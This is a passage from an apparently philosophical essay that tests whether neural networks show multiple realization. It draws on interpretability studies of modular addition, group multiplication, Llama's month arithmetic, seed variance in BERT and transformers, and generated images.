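Here "Clock" means little more than adding with waves. Sager and colleagues explicitly count two networks as running the same algorithm if they share the wave-based computation. Most of the networks in this dispute run Clock in that broad sense, but perhaps none do in the narrow sense Zhong and colleagues use.

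### Two accounts of the same networks

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, in which a network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five items and must output the result of doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and scores each possible answer by how well its matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Clock is a special case of this algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues found the algorithm consistently, but networks with different seeds used different sets of matrices.

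Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the network multiplied matrices. They found units that encoded simple facts, such as that item 1 is certainly not in position 5 of the result. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any rearrangement. When they replaced r with the absolute value in every unit, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which their account explains and the matrix account doesn't.

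Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that every network they examined had both properties the earlier teams had noticed. Each earlier team had described individual units correctly but had not fully explained how the units worked together. Wu and colleagues proposed an account that covers both properties, in which the matrices permute a small set of vectors.

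Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using each one to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A good account should allow a short proof of high accuracy. Across 100 networks, the account based on Stander and colleagues' work guaranteed an accuracy of 0%, and the new one guaranteed 50.4% on average. The new account's guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the other half. A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an account is false, but it suggests that something is missing. Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network that couldn't have worked as Stander and colleagues proposed, and got much the same results.

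The rival algorithms were two descriptions of the same networks, so this case fails the recipe's condition (ii) and was never multiple realization. The half of the networks that Wu and colleagues couldn't explain is a better place to look for a second realizer. Many of these networks lacked some of the units that the new account requires, or had units that didn't fit together in the expected way. But some also had a higher loss and larger weights, so they may be poor versions of the same circuit.

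McCracken and colleagues relied on Stander and colleagues' result when they conjectured that networks learn approximate cosets for every task in this family. Wu and colleagues' findings show that a network can contain cosets throughout while much of its method remains unexplained, though this doesn't refute the conjecture.

### A language model that adds first and wraps around later

The networks discussed so far were all small and trained only on arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months on a circle, so it could in principle rotate August by six places. Instead, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

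Feucht and colleagues found this by swapping activity between runs. They used linear alignment maps with at most 16 dimensions, which avoids most of the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised about unrestricted maps. They could swap the month or the number of months to add just before the hidden units in layer 18, with over 95% success, and the result just after those units.

They then moved activity between tasks. When they inserted the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answered such questions. In the other direction, they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, and the model gave 14, or sometimes 114. Such swaps produced the expected sum (or the sum plus 100) over 60% of the time, and never a month. The model also represented 3 and 15 differently at this stage,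 although both stand for March.

Only 28 hidden units in layer 18 do most of the adding. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other hidden units in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The same units also add hours and weekdays. They use circles too, but these repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic rather than a 12-month year. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model converts the sum back into a month, and they studied only one model.

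### Four conditions and three pairs

We can apply Polger and Shapiro's recipe to three pairs of realizers. In each pair, S1 groups the networks by task function and S2 separates them by internal steps.

| Condition | Constant and standard attention | Disc and torus | Small transformer and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Same kind in S1 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| (ii) Different kinds in S2 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
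| (iii) The difference is relevant | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| (iv) Distinct from variation within the kind | No, on present evidence | Yes | Yes |

Networks with constant and standard attention can both add every pair of numbers correctly, so they meet condition (i). It is less clear that they meet condition (ii), since both have discs in the first layer. S2 would have to separate them by what attention does. That may well be relevant, because attention could be what helps standard networks with opposite pairs. But the difference seems to be one of degree, and Zhong and colleagues called the change continuous. This looks like the case of the slow and fast watches, so the pair fails condition (iv). A particular network that relied mostly on attention might still pass.

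The disc and the torus make a much better case for genuine multiple realization. Adding networks and side-by-side networks can give the same answers, but S2 separates them by the number of independent quantities their hidden units receive. That difference is relevant to how they add, because opposite pairs are a problem for a disc but not for a torus.

The largest distance in the earlier table, 0.29, is encouraging for condition (iv) but not enough, because networks can differ substantially while using the same algorithm. Sager and colleagues equalized the size of the learning signal that each hidden unit received, which raised the effective number of units in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256 without changing the algorithm. This increase was far larger than the variation between seeds. Spreading the computation over more units also made the network more robust to losing units, while concentrating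 it allowed the network to learn subtraction about twice as fast. But the two versions differ in how many units share the computation, and using more units of the same sort is not a new way to add. A disc and a torus differ in kind, because the torus retains information that the disc has lost.

If a network's phases are nearly equal, its points lie on a very flat torus, which is almost a disc. A series of small changes could therefore lead from a torus to a disc, as with Blass's piles of exams, but the extremes are still different. A more serious reservation is that the adding network's phases have to match, because it receives only the sum of the embeddings. The side-by-side network could have learned matching phases but didn't, so its torus is the more informative finding.

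Llama easily meets conditions (ii) and (iii), because it computes an ordinary sum before wrapping it around the modulus, and replacing that sum with a different one changes its answer. It also seems to meet condition (iv), because the small transformers have no equivalent of that ordinary sum. On a circle for numbers modulo 59, for instance, 60 and 1 are the same point.

Llama may not meet condition (i). When the number of months to add was at most 12, it answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Most of its mistakes were on questions where the answer wraps around to the start of the cycle. It was also surprisingly bad at modular arithmetic when the question stated the modulus. Imperfect performance doesn't exclude a system from a kind, as Godman and Fang argued about memory and short-sighted ferrets. But wrapping around distinguishes modular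 addition from ordinary addition, so a critic could reasonably say that Llama has a different capacity that often gives the same answers.

### The same pairs at equal grain

Bechtel and Mundale's test is to describe behaviour and mechanism in equal detail and see whether the same pairs still look like multiple realization. For constant and standard attention, it gives the same result as the recipe. The networks share a task function, a general strategy and, mostly, the shape of their first-layer representations. To tell them apart, we have to describe extra waves in a few units, which is far more detail than we use when we say that both add modulo 59.

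The two criteria give different results for the disc and the torus. On a coarse description, the networks do one task by one method, McCracken and colleagues' template, but a finer description distinguishes two methods. If behaviour means only the answers, it can't be divided to match the two methods, because both networks give the same answer to all 3,481 pairs. But the networks also produce scores, and an adding network's scores fall when a and b are nearly opposite. Someone who follows Bechtel and Mundale can include the scores in the behaviour, in which case there are two behaviours, each with its own mechanism, and no multiple realization.

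I find the conclusion the recipe leads to more convincing here. Bechtel and Mundale complained that philosophers described hunger coarsely without noticing. But modular addition is defined by its answers, so describing it by them isn't careless. A network with less decisive scores is still adding, though scores matter for some purposes, such as predicting how well a network will cope with noise.

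The question of grain counts against the word "universal" in McCracken and colleagues' title. Their template doesn't specify how a network picks out the approximate cosets, which is where the disc and the torus differ, so the two necessarily count as one algorithm. The template still excludes some possible networks, such as one that memorized the table or used something other than waves. The networks can share one algorithm at the template's level of detail and still add in two different ways.

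The template even fits part of what Llama does, since its circles sort sums by remainder. The sum 14, for example, is even and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 or 10. In that respect Llama's addition is closer to the real Chinese Remainder Theorem than anything in the small networks, which mostly use approximate cosets. But those remainders only identify 14, and the model still has to turn 14 into February. Llama and the small transformers share a strategy if it consists only of combining several circles, but not if it includes how the network wraps around.

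Llama's behaviour divides at about the same point. Broadly described, it adds months on a 12-month cycle, but a more detailed description is that it adds well and wraps around badly, as we would expect of a system that does the two separately. Feucht and colleagues looked at questions about months that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. They found that the model had still computed the correct sum in 63% of their tests. Here a finer description of the mechanism goes with a finer description of the behaviour, as Bechtel and Mundale would predict. Bechtel and Mundale's test and the recipe therefore face the same doubt about whether a model that can compute 30 but can't convert it to June is doing modular addition at all.

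## Networks that agree on some inputs and differ on others

Llama's trouble with turning 30 into June left it unclear whether the model does modular addition at all. Small networks raise the same problem, because whether two of them do the same thing depends on which function we take them to compute. A difference is relevant only to a particular function, so we have to choose the function before applying condition (iii).

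Take three networks that each receive two numbers, u and v. Their hidden units just add up weighted inputs, without applying r.

| Network | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | u | 0 | first unit, which gives u |
| B | u + v | v | first unit minus second, which gives u |
| C | u + v | 0 | first unit, which gives u + v |

If v is 0 throughout the test data, all three networks give the same answers and have the same hidden activity. If v can be any number, C computes a different function, but A and B still agree on every input. The second unit now matters to how B works, because silencing it makes B return u + v.

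A and B also differ if we compare how robust they are to changes in their weights. If we add 0.1 to the weight on the first unit's output and enter u = 1 and v = 5, A returns 1.1 and B returns 1.6.

We could also group the networks by what they can learn when we retrain only their output weights. B can learn to return v because its second unit already holds v. A and C can't, because neither has v on its own anywhere in its hidden layer, so this standard groups A with C.

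### Seeds that match on the test set

A test set of sentences leaves many possible inputs untested. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of an added final layer and the order of the training data. Their accuracy on ordinary test sentences was between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

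The copies differed much more on sentence pairs whose shared words are misleading. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", and accuracy on swaps like this ranged from 0% to 66%. Chance was 50%, so even the best copies distinguished who visited whom only weakly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups of copies, one using syntax and the other doing little more than comparing words. It also cites a finding that the groups lie in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

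Networks trained on smaller, artificial tasks fall into more clearly separated groups. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could succeed either by counting brackets or by checking their nesting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ")(", for which the two rules give different answers.

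One cluster of networks followed the counting rule, and another mostly followed the nesting rule, though only three networks rejected every badly nested string. A third cluster, of 18 networks, judged the new strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it would have produced many errors there. Architecture explains part of the clustering, since none of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule. But among networks with the same settings, changing the starting weights or the data order could shift accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

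In the same experiment, Li and colleagues made every attention head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the change had large effects on the new strings. The relevance of the attention patterns therefore depends on the function. They are nearly as irrelevant as a corkscrew's colour if the function is classifying familiar strings, but clearly relevant if it includes the new strings.

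Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found a similar split in networks that turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network should move "does" to the front, but a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". All 50 seeds were perfect on sentences where both rules give the same question. When the training data mixed sentences favouring each rule, the seeds that stabilised scored close to either 100% or 0% on sentences like the unicorn one, while other seeds kept switching during training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used 80 seeds per configuration on the same task and also describes a two-peaked distribution.

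An unusual result from one random seed doesn't always mean that the network uses a different method. Van der Wal and colleagues compared fifty language models, and the two with unusual accuracy were also the only two whose training loss spiked suddenly. These two look more like training accidents than networks that use another method.

### Two ways to keep track of a shuffle

Groups of seeds are more interesting when we know how the networks in each group compute their answers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to work out the order of three or five objects after a series of rearrangements. They found that the models learned one of two mechanisms, and that sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which.

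The associative mechanism combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so eight rearrangements take three rounds. The parity mechanism first works out whether the whole series amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then finds the exact order by combining rearrangements in a similar way. Replacing activity in the middle layers of parity models made them give answers with the wrong parity, so they use the parity step.

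Both kinds of model handled series up to roughly the training length of 100 rearrangements. On longer series, the associative models generally stayed accurate for longer, and the parity models often still got the parity correct once they had begun to get the exact order wrong. This fits Marr's remark that different algorithms fail in different ways.

If the function covers only the lengths that both kinds of model handle, this is a good candidate for multiple realization, because the models reach the same answers by different steps and the difference between them is more than a slightly higher error rate. If the function includes series of any length, the models give different answers, and a critic can say that they compute different functions.

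### Four phases of in-context learning

In-context learning is a network's ability to pick up a pattern from its current input without changing its weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied it in two-layer transformers that predict the next item in a sequence. A Markov chain generated each sequence, using a fixed list of probabilities for what comes after each of ten items. They varied the number of different chains in the training data.

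A network can predict the next item from how common each item is, or from which items follow which. It can generalize, by estimating these statistics from the sequence so far, or memorize, by recognizing one of the training chains and recalling its probabilities. Together, these two choices give four strategies. The team found four phases, depending on the number of chains and the length of training. In each phase, the network's predictions were closest to those of an ideal predictor using a different one of the strategies.

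The networks that used neighbouring items had two quite different mechanisms. Some used an induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current item and predicts from what followed them. In the sequence A B A B A C A, for example, B followed A twice and C followed it once, so the head gives B a probability of about 2/3. The memorizing networks used what the researchers call a task recognition head, which averages information about all the neighbouring pairs into a summary of which chain produced the sequence. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from a different chain, the network predicted according to that chain's probabilities.

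At 94 chains, near the boundary between memorizing and generalizing, the outcome depended on the seed. Some of the 64 networks formed an induction head fairly early, while others still had none after 50,000 training steps.

This is a weak case of multiple realization, even though the mechanisms are strikingly different. The memorizing networks fail on new chains. Even on the training chains, the two strategies give different predictions, because a network can recognize a chain from a shorter sequence than it needs to estimate the chain's probabilities. The networks share a function only if we describe it as loosely as "predicting the next item".

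A better case would be a task recognition head that also handled new chains. Gibson and colleagues report that, with some architectures, a simplified version of the circuit can handle them as well as an induction head can. But they conclude only that transformers could in principle have both mechanisms, so for now this is evidence of multiple realizability, not of multiple realization.

### When a critic may split the function

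In all these cases, a critic can respond with kind-splitting and say that there were two functions all along. The critic is right about the brackets, because counting and nesting are different rules that we could tell apart before anyone looked inside a network. The test data contained no inputs on which the two rules give different answers.

The response becomes less convincing if any difference in behaviour is enough to split a function. The critic's argument would then be:

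1. Two networks share a function only if they behave alike in all circumstances.
2. Networks that use different steps behave differently in some circumstances, if only when someone interferes with one of the steps.
3. Therefore, networks that use different steps never share a function.

This would rule out multiple realization by definition, as one version of the demand for equal grain did, so the critic would no longer be describing how networks learn.

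Defenders of multiple realization can cheat in the opposite direction by choosing a function so narrow that different networks agree on it, as when v is always 0. Both sides need an independent reason for their choice of function, as Polger and Shapiro did when they split memory.

Networks A and B are a useful test because they agree on every input. A critic who claims that they have different functions has to appeal to something else, such as how they respond when we disturb their weights. But disturbing the weights changes the mechanism. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew also respond differently if we saw off one lever, and that is not a good reason to say that they do different jobs.

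However, an engineer who plans to save memory by storing a network's weights imprecisely has good reason to care how the network behaves when its weights are disturbed, so for that engineer A and B do differ in function.

### Equal outputs and unequal noise

Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe worked out the general theory of networks like A, B and C in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They studied networks with one hidden layer and no r, which compute

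output = W₂W₁x

where x is the list of inputs, W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. They described every pair W₁, W₂ that fits the training data as well as possible, and sorted the pairs into families. In the broadest family, networks agree on the training data but may differ elsewhere, as A and C do when v is always 0 in training.

A narrower family contains the networks whose combined map, W₂W₁, is as small as possible. They all compute the same output for every input, but their hidden representations can be almost anything. Like B, they can carry irrelevant information into the hidden layer and cancel it afterwards. In two still narrower families, one with small weights and the other with small hidden activity, the representation is fixed except for rotation and reflection.

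The two kinds of noise affect this freedom differently. In the formulas below, ‖M‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in M, X holds the training inputs, and σ² is the variance of the input noise:

expected extra loss from input noise = (σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖²

expected extra loss from weight noise ∝ ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant

The second formula assumes that the noise in each layer has a suitable size. The effect of input noise depends only on the combined map, which A and B share, so it is the same for both. The effect of weight noise depends separately on the hidden activity and the output weights. The squares of the output weights add up to 1 in A and 2 in B, and B also has more hidden activity. The networks least affected by weight noise therefore don't contain B's detour.

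Something similar happens with r. Rescaling a unit in the |x| network seemed to fail condition (iii), because the output weight cancels the change. But if we add 0.1 to that unit's output weight in both networks and enter 3, the original returns 3.3 and the rescaled one returns 3.6. In an experiment on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, rescaling units likewise increased the damage from weight noise. Rescaling is therefore relevant to how well a network tolerates changes to its weights, though not to its outputs.

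This work provides little evidence about which networks training produces. The theory covers every solution, regardless of how it is found, and the researchers deliberately constructed many of the unusual ones. In one digit network, they rearranged the hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. When they only trained the network, starting from small weights, its representation followed the structure of the task.

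Robustness to input noise can also be a poor basis for grouping seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a network's answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input. For handwritten digits, the correlation between seeds' robustness on one test set and on another was at least 0.966. For the Mars Frost data set, it was as low as 0.311, so a seed could be in the robust group on one test set but not on another.

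### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that generate a picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole image, which shows its output for every input at once. The activity of each hidden unit can also be displayed as an image.

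One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Its weights and connections evolved over many generations until it drew a skull. A second network of the same shape started with random weights and was trained in the usual way to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

The evolved network was symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's hidden units showed a patchwork of patterns, with no clear symmetry until the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture.

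The difference between the networks remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at other combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these checks because the trained network might have been just as orderly when viewed through combinations of units, as with rotated representations. The difference also appeared with two other images, though three images from one website are a small sample.

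These two networks make a stronger case than A and B, because nobody designed the trained network to be different. A critic can't split the function based on what the networks draw, or based on the changes to single weights, since those again interfere with the mechanism. Kumar and colleagues think the difference also matters because an orderly network should be easier to build on. People often train a network on one task and then adapt it to another, so this gives a critic a better reason to split the function.

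### What a network learns next

Yang and Park (2026) measured this directly in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers, differing only in their seeds, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the networks had to infer its location from the statements. Their final losses were all within 5% of one another.

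Yang and Park then trained the networks to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The training examples used either four cities in the Americas or four elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and the original loss poorly predicted which networks would do well.

To find the cause, they took two networks that had done badly and trained them to imitate a good one. Copying its internal representation raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Copying its outputs left them at about 0.07, although their predictions became more like the good network's. So the representation affects how well a network learns the new task in a way that can't be seen from the outputs.

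The better map of the cities seems to make little difference if we define the function by the original statements, but it is plainly relevant if we include the ability to learn about angles. Even so, these networks don't seem to form two kinds. Yang and Park sorted them into four tiers by cut-offs in accuracy, and a ranking from worse to better is closer to the difference between slow and fast watches than to that between mechanical and quartz ones. The poor networks and the good one also agreed on only about 81% of next characters to begin with, so they were never a clear case of different networks computing the same function.

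### What counts as one task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give reason to doubt our assumption so far that we know which inputs belong to a task. They looked for circuits in three language models, using several versions of each of four tasks. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a particular box. The versions differed in details such as whether the question was about the first box mentioned or the eighth.

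Researchers found a circuit for each version of a task and tested it on other versions. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it does no better than a baseline. In one model, the circuit for the first box scored 0.93 on questions about the first box but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on the other version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

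The 86 one-way results are ambiguous, because one circuit may include everything the other needs and more. Even the seven two-way failures don't prove that the algorithms differ, since each circuit contains only the 5% of connections that seem most important, and it could fail because a few others are missing. Conversely, a circuit that works on all the inputs may not be a single mechanism. When the team mixed box questions with ordinary addition, they obtained one circuit that scored 0.70 on the boxes and 0.92 on addition, though the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes.

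Rai and colleagues recommend grouping examples by the computation they rely on, then finding a circuit for each group. This is sensible for understanding a mechanism, but if the groups also define the tasks, each task will have one mechanism by definition, just as it does for the critic who splits every function. The groups also aren't always reliable. The team's automatic method largely separated the versions in the seven clearest pairs, but for the other pairs its circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups.

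It seems better to define the task by the questions and their correct answers. Naming the object in the eighth box is then the same task as naming the object in the first, and a single model may use more than one mechanism for it. Two models could also share a mechanism for the first box and use different ones for the eighth, so anyone who claims the models run the same algorithm should specify for which questions.
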